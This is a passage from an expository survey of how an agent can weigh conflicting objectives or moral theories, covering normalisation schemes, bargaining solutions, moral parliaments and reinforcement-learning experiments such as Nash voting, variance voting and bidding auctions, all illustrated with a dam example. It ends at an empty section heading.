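The variance method has a limited advantage over the range method. Suppose an objective gives most options values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but gives one in a thousand a value of 100. A random sample of 100 options will include none of the valuable ones about 90% of the time. When that happens, the agent underestimates the range by a factor of about 100 and the standard deviation by a factor of about 11. The second error is much smaller, but would still be large enough to decide most conflicts between objectives.

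Sampling also requires a distribution over policies, which is again the option measure, so an adversary who can't add a policy to a list may still be able to make the agent draw some policies more often than others. The Borda rule depends on how finely someone divides the options. If the operator describes C's gate settings to the nearest minute and B's to the nearest day, each slightly worse version of C adds 1 to C's score and only 0.48 to B's.

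One commenter suggested scaling the theories so that an extra dollar has the same value under each, which doesn't depend on the list of options. A theory that gives dollars little or no value would then get enormous weight, so the commenter proposed using a small slice of everything the agent owns instead. The commenter later noticed a worse problem with theories that have diminishing returns. Spending less on such a theory makes each extra dollar more valuable under it, which lowers its weight, so the agent spends even less on it, until it spends nothing.

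### Repairs and what they cost

**Fixing the measure in advance.** If the operator fixes the option measure before anyone proposes new options, a new option can get a tiny share of it. This works well for the Borda rule, because an option can't add more than its own share to any score. The variance method is less secure because its values have no limit. An option with a measure of one in a thousand and an energy value of −10,000 still cuts energy's multiplier to about a ninth of what it was.

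Range normalisation ignores the measure, but the operator can average the range over possible decisions, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes. If emptying the reservoir is possible in 1% of months, fish's average range is 101 and C still wins. For A to win, the company would have to make emptying possible in more than about 8% of months. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the prior and that a real discovery about what the dam can do hardly affects the scale.

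**Merging equivalent options.** Exact copies are easy to merge, but near-copies require a tolerance. B and D differ by 10% of the energy range and 5% of the fish range. If the operator merges options that differ by no more than 10% of the range on each objective, and keeps B, the Borda rule picks C by 1.04 to 1.00, even though no one has added an option. The tolerance also needs a unit for each objective, and using a share of the range makes the result depend on the extremes again.

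**Ignoring dominated options.** All three options the company and the agency added at the start are dominated. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, propose taking each person's range only over undominated outcomes, including lotteries. They note that Kenneth Arrow called the ordinary zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated options can affect it. Their version satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which removing options doesn't change the differences between the others as long as everyone's best outcome and worst undominated outcome stay the same.

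For the dam, their rule gives both objectives a range of 100, and emptying the reservoir no longer matters. The same filter also has side effects on other schemes. If the operator drops only D, variance normalisation still picks A, by 1.17 to 1.16. If the operator also drops B, which a lottery between A and C dominates, only A and C remain, and every scheme chooses the one that the more heavily weighted objective prefers. The filter also requires the operator to know which outcomes are undominated, and that is most of what an agent exploring a new problem still has to learn.

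The company can get around the filter too. Suppose it finds a way to run the dam that yields 101 units of energy but scores −100 for fish. This option yields one more unit of energy than any other, so nothing dominates it and the filter doesn't remove it. It doubles the range for fish, and A wins with 0.74, against 0.52 for C and 0.48 for the new option.

Max-mean normalisation sets each objective's zero at its expected value under a random policy. Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* notes that this policy can be ambiguous. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it isn't clear whether a random policy should treat them as two options or twenty-one. Armstrong instead sets zero at the objective's expected value under random dictatorship, where a randomly chosen objective decides, and divides by the gap between that value and the objective's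 best outcome. Adding clones of existing options, or options that no objective ranks first, doesn't change the resulting scale.

At the dam, random dictatorship gives energy 48 and fish 52 in expectation, so the gaps are 52 and 48, and C wins. But an objective with more weight does better under random dictatorship, which makes its gap smaller and its multiplier larger. The agent then multiplies by the weight again. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gaps would be 10 and 90, and energy would have 81 times the influence of fish instead of nine times. Armstrong calls this double counting and isn't sure how serious it is.

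The company's last trick also works against this method. A commenter on the essay warns that an agent might nominate an action slightly worse for itself to ruin the others' position. The company can do this without that sacrifice, because the option worth 101 to energy really is energy's favourite. Random dictatorship would now choose it 48% of the time, which lowers fish's expected value from 52 to 4 and doubles its gap from 48 to 96. A then beats C by 0.91 to 0.54, although the operator never uses the added option.

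## Bargaining rules that need a fallback outcome instead of a scale

If the power company and the fisheries agency negotiated over the dam, they wouldn't need a common scale for energy and fish. Each would compare a proposed deal with what it would get if the talks failed. In 1950 John Nash showed how to pick a deal from that information alone, and philosophers have since applied the method to a single agent with conflicting objectives.

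### The Nash solution

The outcome that follows if there is no deal is the *disagreement point*, or fallback. Let $d_i$ be its value to objective $i$, and let $w_i$ be the objective's weight. The weighted Nash solution considers only options and lotteries that leave no objective below its fallback, and picks the one that maximises

$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(x)-d_i\bigr)^{w_i}.$$

Rescaling an objective doesn't change which option is chosen. If $u_i$ becomes $a_iu_i+b_i$, then $d_i$ becomes $a_id_i+b_i$, so the gain over the fallback is multiplied by $a_i$. This multiplies every option's product by $a_i^{w_i}$, so the same option still has the highest product.

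According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the unweighted version is the only rule that is Pareto-optimal, ignores rescaling, treats all parties alike and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. In bargaining theory, that last condition means that removing options the rule didn't pick, while keeping the disagreement point fixed, doesn't change the result. Dropping equal treatment allows for weights. (The "Nash voting" that some researchers use to train agents is a different procedure.)

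For the dam, suppose the disagreement point gives each objective its worst score, which is 0. Lotteries between A and C do better than B and D, so the operator only has to choose a probability $p$ for A. The product $(100p)^{0.48}(100(1-p))^{0.52}$ is highest at $p=0.48$. The operator therefore picks A with probability 48% and C with probability 52%, as random dictatorship does. If lotteries aren't allowed, the operator picks B, because A and C each give one objective no gain, so their products are zero.

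The rule still implies a scale, but the scale depends on the solution. Near the solution, one more unit of utility for objective $i$ raises the logarithm of the product by about $w_i/(u_i-d_i)$. The agent therefore acts as if it were adding up utilities, with these ratios as the multipliers. In the dam example, the multipliers are 0.48/48 and 0.52/52, which both equal 0.01, so A and C tie, as they must if the agent is willing to randomise between them.

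The Nash bargaining solution and range normalisation can choose a compromise outright for exactly the same weights, even though bargaining is supposed to be good at finding compromises. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example in which two theories value three options at 1 and 0, 0.7 and 0.7, and 0 and 1. If the Nash solution uses the worst outcomes as its fallback, both rules pick the middle option whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, and they differ only outside that interval. At a weight of 0.8, range normalisation picks the first theory's favourite option, while the Nash solution gives that option a one-third chance and the middle option a two-thirds chance.

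### Equal shares of the possible gain

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. It picks the Pareto-optimal outcome that gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain over the disagreement point. Like the Nash solution, it picks the same outcome if a party's utilities are rescaled. The usual version has no weights, so in the dam example it gives A and C a 50% chance each.

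The rules differ more if B is worth 95 to fish instead of 10. The Nash solution then picks B for certain, which gives 55 to energy and 95 to fish. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with a 71% chance of B and a 29% chance of A, which gives both objectives 67.9. Compared with B, the lottery gives energy about 13 more and fish about 27 less.

The equal-fractions rule works poorly when some parties want the same thing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers three parties dividing a surplus, two of which have the same utility function. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the pair half of the surplus, as if they were one party, while the Nash solution gives them two thirds. The weighted Nash solution also stays the same if the operator splits the fish objective into two identical objectives with a weight of 0.26 each, because the weights are exponents, which add.

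### Choosing a disagreement point

When people negotiate, the disagreement point is usually what will happen if they fail to agree. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as a choice to be judged by its results. They consider three candidates: the worst outcome for each theory, random dictatorship, and an outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

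The choice makes a large difference at the dam. Any lottery between A and C gives the two objectives a total of 100. The Nash solution gives each objective its fallback value plus a share of the remainder equal to its weight, so energy gets

$$d_E+0.48\,(100-d_E-d_F),$$

as long as this is between 0 and 100. That number is also the percentage chance of A.

| Disagreement point | Value to E | Value to F | Chance of A |
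|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for each | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Random dictatorship | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| Leave the dam on setting D | 45 | 5 | 69% |
| Leave the dam on setting A | 100 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, energy already has its best outcome, so any change would make at least one objective worse off. A rule that uses the current setting as the fallback will therefore never move away from A.

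Using the worst outcomes brings back the problem of irrelevant options. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah has to choose between grant proposals and is unsure whether utilitarianism should count all sentient creatures or only humans.

| Proposal | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
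| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat research, the worst outcomes, which set the fallback, are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution picks the disease programme. Adding the rat research moves the fallback to −50 and 0. The Nash solution then picks the cash transfers, because the product of their gains over the fallback is 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease programme. Adding an option that torments rats therefore reduces the influence of the only theory that gives weight to their welfare.

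Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst outcome among only the Pareto-optimal options, which excludes the rat research. They consider bargaining and normalisation about equally good on this point, because someone who equalises ranges or variances can apply the same filter.

### One decision at a time, or all at once

In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which gives most weight to preventing extinction, and common-sense morality, which gives most weight to not killing.

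| Combined choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over all four combinations together, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin twice, and her expected result is 0 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault, because nobody can plan a whole lifetime at once and any smaller unit seems arbitrary. They argue that maximising expected choice-worthiness gives Jenny the same answer either way if the theories agree that the issues are separable.

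That holds only if the scale stays fixed. An agent that rescaled the theories for each decision would find Jenny's options tied both times, so a narrow normalisation scheme has the same fault.

Their other main objection concerns risk. James wants to divide a donation between fighting poverty and helping animals, and under each of his theories, every extra dollar for its favoured cause is equally valuable. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, the Nash solution is to split the money in proportion to his credences. But the rule ranks this split equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin.

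The rule has this feature because it applies the logarithm to each theory's expected gain. It avoids leaving any theory with a low expectation, but it can still allow an actual outcome that is terrible for one of them. It also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. At the dam, with the worst outcomes as the fallback, A and C both have a product of zero, yet the rule ranks a mixture of the two above either one.

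### Extreme theories

The Nash solution is harder for an extreme theory to take over, since multiplying all of a theory's values by $10^{100}$ changes nothing. But a bad enough fallback can have the same effect as enormous stakes. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of one theory and must choose between that theory's favourite option and the other theory's. The two options differ by 1 unit on each theory. If the fallback is 99 units worse than the less favoured option on the first theory, and no worse than the less favoured option on the second, the condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies that the agent should follow the 1% theory with certainty. The first theory gains so much from any agreement that the second has almost all of the bargaining power.

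In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness, and said that the best reason to resist this conclusion is fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, they softened their conclusion, finding bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Giving each theory a budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend bargaining with a different disagreement point. They start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split her money in proportion to her credences in the theories that recommend them. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, proposed giving each theory such a share of the agent's resources. In the later paper, each theory has an imaginary representative who owns that share and may spend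 it or make a deal. The disagreement point is the outcome if each representative spends their own share as their theory recommends.

Deals matter when the theories would otherwise undo each other's work. Suppose Jane is split equally between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is wrong. Left alone, one representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the values are

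$$10f-10c+3m \quad\text{and}\quad -10f+10c+3m.$$

Under both theories, the fallback is worth 0 and spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3. Spending everything on nets is the Nash solution, although neither theory ranks it first.

Many choices can't be divided like money. In the Mining Safari case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which each animal's life counts the same, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's.

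| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Protect neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Split the bricks between the shafts | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks proportionally kills every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each representative a 50% chance of deciding by lottery. If the representatives make no deal, the lottery's expected value is 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Protecting neither shaft is worth more on both views, 16 and 8 respectively, so both representatives agree to it.

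Protecting neither shaft is a good answer, but it isn't a reason to prefer bargaining to a scale, because range and variance normalisation both rank it first. With equal credences, range normalisation gives it a score of 0.8, against 0.75 for saving only the giraffes or only the canaries.

If no deal is possible, the agent falls back on the lottery. An agent with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would then have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive, so they also offer a version in which the agent does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. In that version, the dam operator picks C.

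Their answer to the problem about Jenny is that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on a combination of two actions, so she should consider all four combinations and follow each theory on the action where its stakes are higher. This is less arbitrary than choosing a unit by hand. But it makes the balance between two objectives depend on how far ahead the agent can plan, so two agents with the same objectives and weights could make different choices because one is a better planner.

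### A parliament that votes by lottery

Nick Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament in 2006. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that its delegates use *proportional chances voting*. After negotiating, each delegate votes for one option, and an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions, because the minority might win the draw.

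Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that considers only human welfare and favours the pork pie, 30% in one that counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals and 20% in a prohibition on pork. My Favourite Theory picks the pie and My Favourite Option picks linguine with clams. They expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, because nobody strongly objects to it.

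They suggest that a parliament can also choose compromises that no weighted sum would select, but this is less likely than it sounds with their voting rule and two theories. Without a deal, the delegates face a lottery between the two theories' favourite options. If we scale the theories so that these favourites tie, any option that both sides prefer to the lottery has a higher weighted sum than either favourite. At the dam, the original option B would give fish 10, compared with an expected 52 from the lottery, so the agency's delegates would refuse it.

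Newberry and Ord don't want an agent to act on an option with very little support, so they let the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, and then pick the option with the most votes. Imaginary delegates can be kept unaware of this, but real representatives would notice. In the dam example, the agency holds 52% of the votes, so once it knew the rule, it could refuse every compromise and get C. Newberry and Ord also assume that delegates don't misreport their values, which can't simply be assumed if the company and the agency submit the values themselves.

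The parliament has the same difficulty as the Nash solution with separate decisions, and Newberry and Ord concede that making all the decisions at once would be intractably complex.

### Rescaling by what control is worth

Two of Stuart Armstrong's proposals borrow the idea of a fallback outcome from bargaining theory but still add up utilities. The earlier one, the *mutual worth* solution in *Gains from trade* (2013), sets each party's utility to zero at the fallback and to one at the outcome it would get by controlling all of the other party's decisions.

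Armstrong gives the example of a slug that owns at most one leaf and a republic that spans a galaxy. The republic would gain a leaf by controlling the slug, while the slug would gain a galaxy's worth of leaves by controlling the republic. Dividing each side's utility by its gain gives the republic an enormous multiplier and the slug a tiny one, so the sum reflects their difference in power.

Comments on the essay describe several ways to exploit its rule. Suppose Alice owns slightly more than Carol and both value every unit of resources equally. Alice has slightly less to gain from controlling Carol than Carol has from controlling Alice, so Alice's multiplier is higher and she gets everything. Alice should therefore refuse a gift that would benefit them both if it would leave Carol slightly richer than her. The rule also rewards agents for claiming to be easily satisfied. In another example,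 Alice and Bob own one unit each, but Bob gets little benefit from a second unit. Control of Alice is then worth so little to him that his multiplier is ten times hers, and he ends up with 1.9 of the two units.

Armstrong accepts that a party can lose from such a deal, but argues that the total is at least as high as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so a party that is equally likely to be on either side of future deals can expect to do at least as well. This argument works only if the party really can't tell which side it is more likely to be on. A party that knows it is usually the poorer one should want a different rule.

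Armstrong's later random-dictator normalisation has the same form, with random dictatorship as the fallback. It counts a large objective's weight twice, and it gives the same advantage to a group of nine objectives that agree, out of ten with equal weight. The Nash solution avoids this even with the same fallback. If the only options are two objectives' favourites, nothing improves on random dictatorship for both, so an objective with a weight of 0.1 keeps its 10% chance of getting its favourite.

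### Manipulating the fallback

The Nash solution removes the incentive to change an objective's units, but it creates an incentive to change the disagreement point. In the dam formula, energy gains 0.48 for every unit the company lowers the fallback for fish, and 0.52 for every unit it raises the fallback for energy.

The company can do this with an option that nobody will use. If the fallback consists of the worst outcomes, the company can point out that the operator could empty the reservoir. This lowers fish's fallback from 0 to −100 and raises the chance of A from 48% to 96%. The agency can reply with the scheme to pump water uphill, which lowers the chance to 44%. Restricting the fallback to Pareto-optimal options doesn't stop the company, because the option that yields 101 units of energy and −100 for fish is Pareto-optimal and also raises the chance of A to 96%. If the fallback is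 random dictatorship, the same option raises the chance to 71%.

A fallback fixed from outside protects against added options but not against threats. In 1953 Nash analysed a version in which the parties first choose what they will do if the talks fail. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example where two players who act independently get 3 each. With that as the fallback, the Nash solution gives each of them 4. But the second player has another action that would lower the first player's payoff by 6 and its own by only 1. If the second player can commit to that action, it gets 4.75 and the first player gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 the first player would have had without bargaining.

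*Gains from trade* uses the default to distinguish threats, which make the status quo worse, from offers, which improve it. A sensible policy for the operator is therefore to fix the fallback before the representatives can affect it and ignore any later changes they cause. However, someone still has to choose the original fallback, and a representative who had already got the dam set to A would benefit from having it fixed there.

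Representatives can also misreport their attitudes to risk. Suppose B is worth 95 to fish and 55 to energy, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. If the reports are honest, the Nash solution picks B. Now suppose the company reports that B is worth only 10. It is claiming that it would trade B for a lottery between A and C if the chance of A were above 10%, when it would really require 55%. The operator then gives A a 42% chance and B 58%. The true expected value for energy rises from 55 to 74, while the value for fish falls from 95 to about 55.

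If the company went too far and reported less than 5, B would no longer beat lotteries between A and C, and energy would end up with 48. Under range normalisation, the report of 10 wouldn't help the company, because B would still win by 0.54 to 0.52.

### When nobody knows what can be gained

With a known, fixed fallback, the Nash solution needs less information about extremes than range normalisation does. Suppose again that B is worth 95 to fish and that the fallback is 0 for both objectives. If the company then discovers that A yields 110 units of energy instead of 100, the Nash solution is still B, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because it depends on the most each objective could gain. Energy's share rises from 67.9 to about 72 and fish's falls to about 66. An agent using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution while still exploring its options would have to keep adjusting the balance,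 even when its discoveries didn't affect the best compromise.

If the fallback is the worst outcome for each objective, this advantage disappears, because the agent has to find those outcomes first. If the fallback is random dictatorship, the agent has to know the best outcome for each objective and how that outcome affects the others. Doing nothing is often the easiest fallback to observe, but it favours whichever objective the current situation serves.

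Mistakes about the fallback matter most when there is little to gain. If the dam operator thinks the fallback scores 60 on energy and 50 on fish, no option or lottery in the original table reaches both scores, and the rule gives no answer. If an objective can gain only a thousandth of a unit over the fallback, its implied multiplier is very large, and an error of another thousandth in the fallback score can change the choice completely.

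When the stakes are uncertain, the agent can apply a bargaining rule, like a scale, either to its whole plan beforehand or after it learns which world it is in. In the earlier example with objectives P and Q, if an objective without the resource gets its fallback of 0, the Nash solution gives the same choices as range normalisation in both cases.

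## Experiments with agents trained under rival moral theories

So far the dam operator has had a complete table of values. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the values while it acts. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. At the dam, the state might be the water level, the action a gate setting and the reward the energy sold that day. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to raise the total reward over time. Many methods also learn a *value estimate* $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. An agent with several objectives can learn a separate value estimate for each.

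Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman were the first to train agents this way under moral uncertainty, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, released in 2020 and presented at a machine learning conference in 2021. In their set-up, each moral theory has its own reward function. At every step, each theory casts a positive or negative vote on each action, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. They also considered random dictatorship, in which the agent draws one theory at every step and follows it, but such an agent will sooner or later follow even a very improbable theory. A theory with 0.1% credence would have a 63% chance of being followed at least once in 1,000 steps.

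### Two ways of casting votes

In *Nash voting*, each theory has a player, a neural network trained to make the agent do well by that theory. All players start an episode (one run through the task) with the same budget, and the absolute value of each vote is deducted from it. In an example from the conference talk, the player for a theory with 20% credence votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for flicking a switch, which uses 3 of its remaining 3.5 units. The player for a theory with 80% credence votes −0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for flicking the switch. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for flicking the switch, so the agent flicks it. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

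The method multiplies each theory's votes, rather than its budget, by its credence, for a reason given in the paper's supplement. Suppose the credences scaled the budgets instead, giving deontology 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, and a vote of size $v$ used $v^2$ of the budget. Deontology could then cast a vote of $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$ and would lose to utilitarianism's $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$. But if the designer split deontology into two variants that agreed about this case, each with a budget of 0.2, together they would cast $2\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.89$ and win. Multiplying the votes by the credences removes the advantage of splitting.

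*Variance voting* has no players. The agent learns a value estimate $Q_i$ for each theory and picks the action with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of its values over the actions available in state $s$. A second network learns $\sigma_i^2$, the variance over actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. The scale is therefore the same in every state, as in a broad scheme, and the agent's own behaviour supplies the option measure.

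That dependence can stop training from settling. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case where two equally credible theories disagree about which of two branches to take. Each branch leads to a decision with higher stakes for the theory that favoured that branch. Taking the branch therefore raises that theory's average variance (to 1,300, against 1,252 for the other), which shrinks its votes, so the other theory wins and the agent switches branches. The same then happens in reverse. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a policy that randomises between the branches would settle, but they didn't test one.

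### The illusion of control

The most familiar way to learn values is *Q-learning*, which trains the estimate for each theory towards

$$r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a').$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Taking the maximum means assuming that the agent's next action will be the best one by theory $i$. This assumption is often false when several theories share control, and researchers call the mistake the *illusion of control*.

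Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate it with a version of the trolley problem. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but must first lie to a guard who protects him. The utilitarian theory counts only the people harmed. The deontological theory penalizes the lie, and penalizes the push much more. Suppose five people are on the tracks. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning puts the utilitarian value of lying at −1, because it assumes the push will follow, and the value of not lying at −5. That gap can be large enough for lying to win the vote. At the next step, the deontological vote against pushing wins, so the agent has lied and the trolley still hits five people. Doing nothing would have been just as good under utilitarianism and better under deontology.

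The Q-learning agent made this mistake at many combinations of credences and stakes. The variance agent therefore uses *Sarsa*, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. If the agent isn't going to push the man, it learns that lying is also worth −5 under utilitarianism, so it no longer has a reason to lie. With this change, the agent almost never lied without pushing, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the few exceptions to unstable training. The Pareto guarantee for weighted sums therefore holds for a learning agent only if its value estimates account for which theories will control later decisions.

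### What the agents chose

The other experiments also use trolley problems on small grids, with $X$ people on the main track. The table gives the values that Ecoffet and Lehman assigned to each outcome.

| Problem | Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Flick the switch, harming one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
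| | Flick the switch, harming two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Flick the switch, harming one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | Trigger a catastrophe | −300 | −10 |

During training, $X$ varied between 1 and 10. The credences were an input to the networks, so a designer could change them without retraining. After 10 million training steps, Ecoffet and Lehman recorded the agent's choice for 300 splits of credence combined with 300 values of $X$.

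In the classic problem, Nash voting followed the theory with more credence, however many people ($X$) were on the track. The player representing each theory had only one decision to influence, so it put its whole voting budget on its preferred option. Narrow normalisation has the same effect whenever there are two options. Under variance voting, the agent needed less credence in utilitarianism to flick the switch as $X$ rose. If this were the agent's only decision and $X$ were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the formula would require about 84% credence to save two people and 37% to save ten. Multiplying deontology's values by ten made no difference to variance voting but strongly affected an agent that added up the raw values.

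Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to stakes when the budget had to last for two trolley problems in each episode. If few people were on the track in the first problem, the players saved some of their budget for the second, whose stakes they didn't yet know. A limited budget can therefore make a player's votes reflect how much is at stake, but only if the player expects to need the budget later.

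In the double problem, flicking the switch is a natural compromise. With ten people on the main track, it is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards and avoids the outcome that deontology rates worst. Variance voting chose the switch when the credences were fairly close, and more often as $X$ rose. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting chose only pushing or doing nothing, because the player with more credence could always counter the other's votes and get its preferred action.

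To test whether tactical voting caused that, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the players without a fixed opponent. In each episode, a player could represent utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial theory that rated the switch worst. When they tested utilitarianism against deontology after this training, Nash voting sometimes chose the switch, so knowing the rival's preferences had evidently been part of the problem.

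The doomsday problem reverses the result. It adds a catastrophic option that both theories rate far below the others. Neither Nash voting nor variance voting ever chose the catastrophe, and Nash voting made the same choices as before. But variance voting often changed from flicking the switch to doing nothing, because the catastrophe increases the spread of utilitarian values more than that of deontological ones. If the scale came from a single choice with ten people on the track, the agent would need about 77% credence in utilitarianism to flick the switch, up from 50% without the catastrophe.

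This is the emptied reservoir trick applied to a trained agent. Deleting dominated options would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that ranks catastrophe highly would bring the option back, even if that theory had a tiny credence. They suggest computing the variance only from actions the current policy takes, but leave that for future work.

### Strategic players and honest estimates

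Training rewards the Nash players for outcomes, which gives them a reason to vote strategically, but it rewards the networks in variance voting only for accurate estimates. The experiments therefore compare strategic votes with honest ones, as well as two rules for limiting votes.

A derivation in the supplement shows how much of the difference comes from honesty. Suppose a Nash player must cast votes of the form $(Q_i(s,a)-\beta_i(s))/\alpha_i$, so that they always represent its theory's true preferences, and suppose a vote costs its square. The player can choose only $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i(s)$. Adding a constant to every vote in a state doesn't affect the choice, so the player picks the $\beta_i(s)$ that costs least, which is the mean value in that state. It then makes $\alpha_i$ as small as the budget allows. If the sequence of states is fixed and the budget is one unit per action per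 step, this gives

$$\alpha_i=\sqrt{\text{average over states of }\sigma_i^2(s)},$$

which is variance voting. Under these assumptions, variance voting is Nash voting by players that can't lie.

These experiments didn't include strategic players trained under variance normalisation, so the good results don't show that the method resists misreporting. A calculation from the double problem suggests that it doesn't. In a single choice with ten people on the track, 52% credence in deontology and 48% in utilitarianism, the agent flicks the switch if both players report their theories' true values. If deontology's player instead reports the exact reverse of the utilitarian values, the agent does nothing, which deontology ranks highest. With two theories, a player with more than half the weight can always get its favourite outcome if it knows the other's report, because it can cancel the other's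 votes and still have weight left over. The other player could change its own report in response, but the compromise would still not be safe.

The revised paper describes another flaw in Nash voting, which its experiments don't test. A player's votes affect which situations the agent gets into, so a player can gain by creating situations where its rivals must use up their budgets to prevent a disaster, leaving them nothing for later decisions. At the dam, the energy player could push early in the month for water levels that threaten the fish, then run the dam as it liked once the fish player had used up its budget. Nash voting can therefore be manipulated through the threat of a catastrophe, even though a catastrophic option that goes unused doesn't affect its result.

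The trolley experiments are good evidence that these failures can happen, but not of how often they would. Ecoffet and Lehman used one training run for each variant. Several Nash voting runs never settled, and for unstable runs they published the plot they judged closest to an equilibrium. They also set every value by hand, so the agents never had to recognise harm or a lie in a realistic scene, and nobody had to find out how extreme the outcomes could be.

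In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish moral terms that come in degrees, such as "good", from terms that don't, such as "wrong". A deontologist who thinks that pushing the man is simply wrong might reject the claim that it is four times as bad as flicking the switch. Rewards always come in degrees, so the double problem can't show how an agent should treat the deontologist's view.

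### Bidding for control

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a method that resembles Nash voting but deducts players' bids for influence from their rewards. Each objective has its own policy, the policies bid for control over the next few steps, and the highest bidder acts. The deduction discourages a policy from bidding high when little is at stake. Depending on the rule, it applies to the winner alone or to every bidder.

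Shabadi and Mallik prove that if only the winner pays, the policy with the most to gain from control wins in any equilibrium without randomised bids, provided its lead is large enough and the maximum bid is high enough. If all policies pay and there are at least three of them, that policy wins with probability $1-G_2/(2G_1)$, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the largest and second-largest gains. With gains of 4 and 2, the probability is 75%.

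In Shabadi and Mallik's main test, a robot on a 30-by-30 grid has to feed eight moving cats before they disappear. The score is the number of requests completed minus the number that expire. Averaged over ten runs, the auction scored 72.5 when every bidder paid and 49.4 when only the winner did. A single policy trained on all the objectives scored 51.8 with rewards weighted by urgency, and below zero in its other three versions. The single policy's score therefore depended heavily on the weights, and only the auction in which every bidder paid clearly beat its best version. When bids were free, every policy overbid and performance fell.

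This is direct evidence that trained policies learn to exaggerate and that a penalty for bidding can restrain them. But the penalty is measured in units of reward. If someone multiplies one objective's rewards by ten, its gain from control also grows tenfold while the penalty for a given bid stays the same, so its policy can benefit from bidding more. This problem doesn't arise with the cats because every feeding objective uses the same kind of reward. When Shabadi and Mallik added a policy for charging the robot's battery, they gave it a bid boost that depended on the battery level. An auction for energy and fish would likewise need a scale first. A Nash voting budget needs no common unit because it can only be used for votes, but for the same reason players use all of it on trivial decisions when they expect no others.

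### Language models as moral advisers

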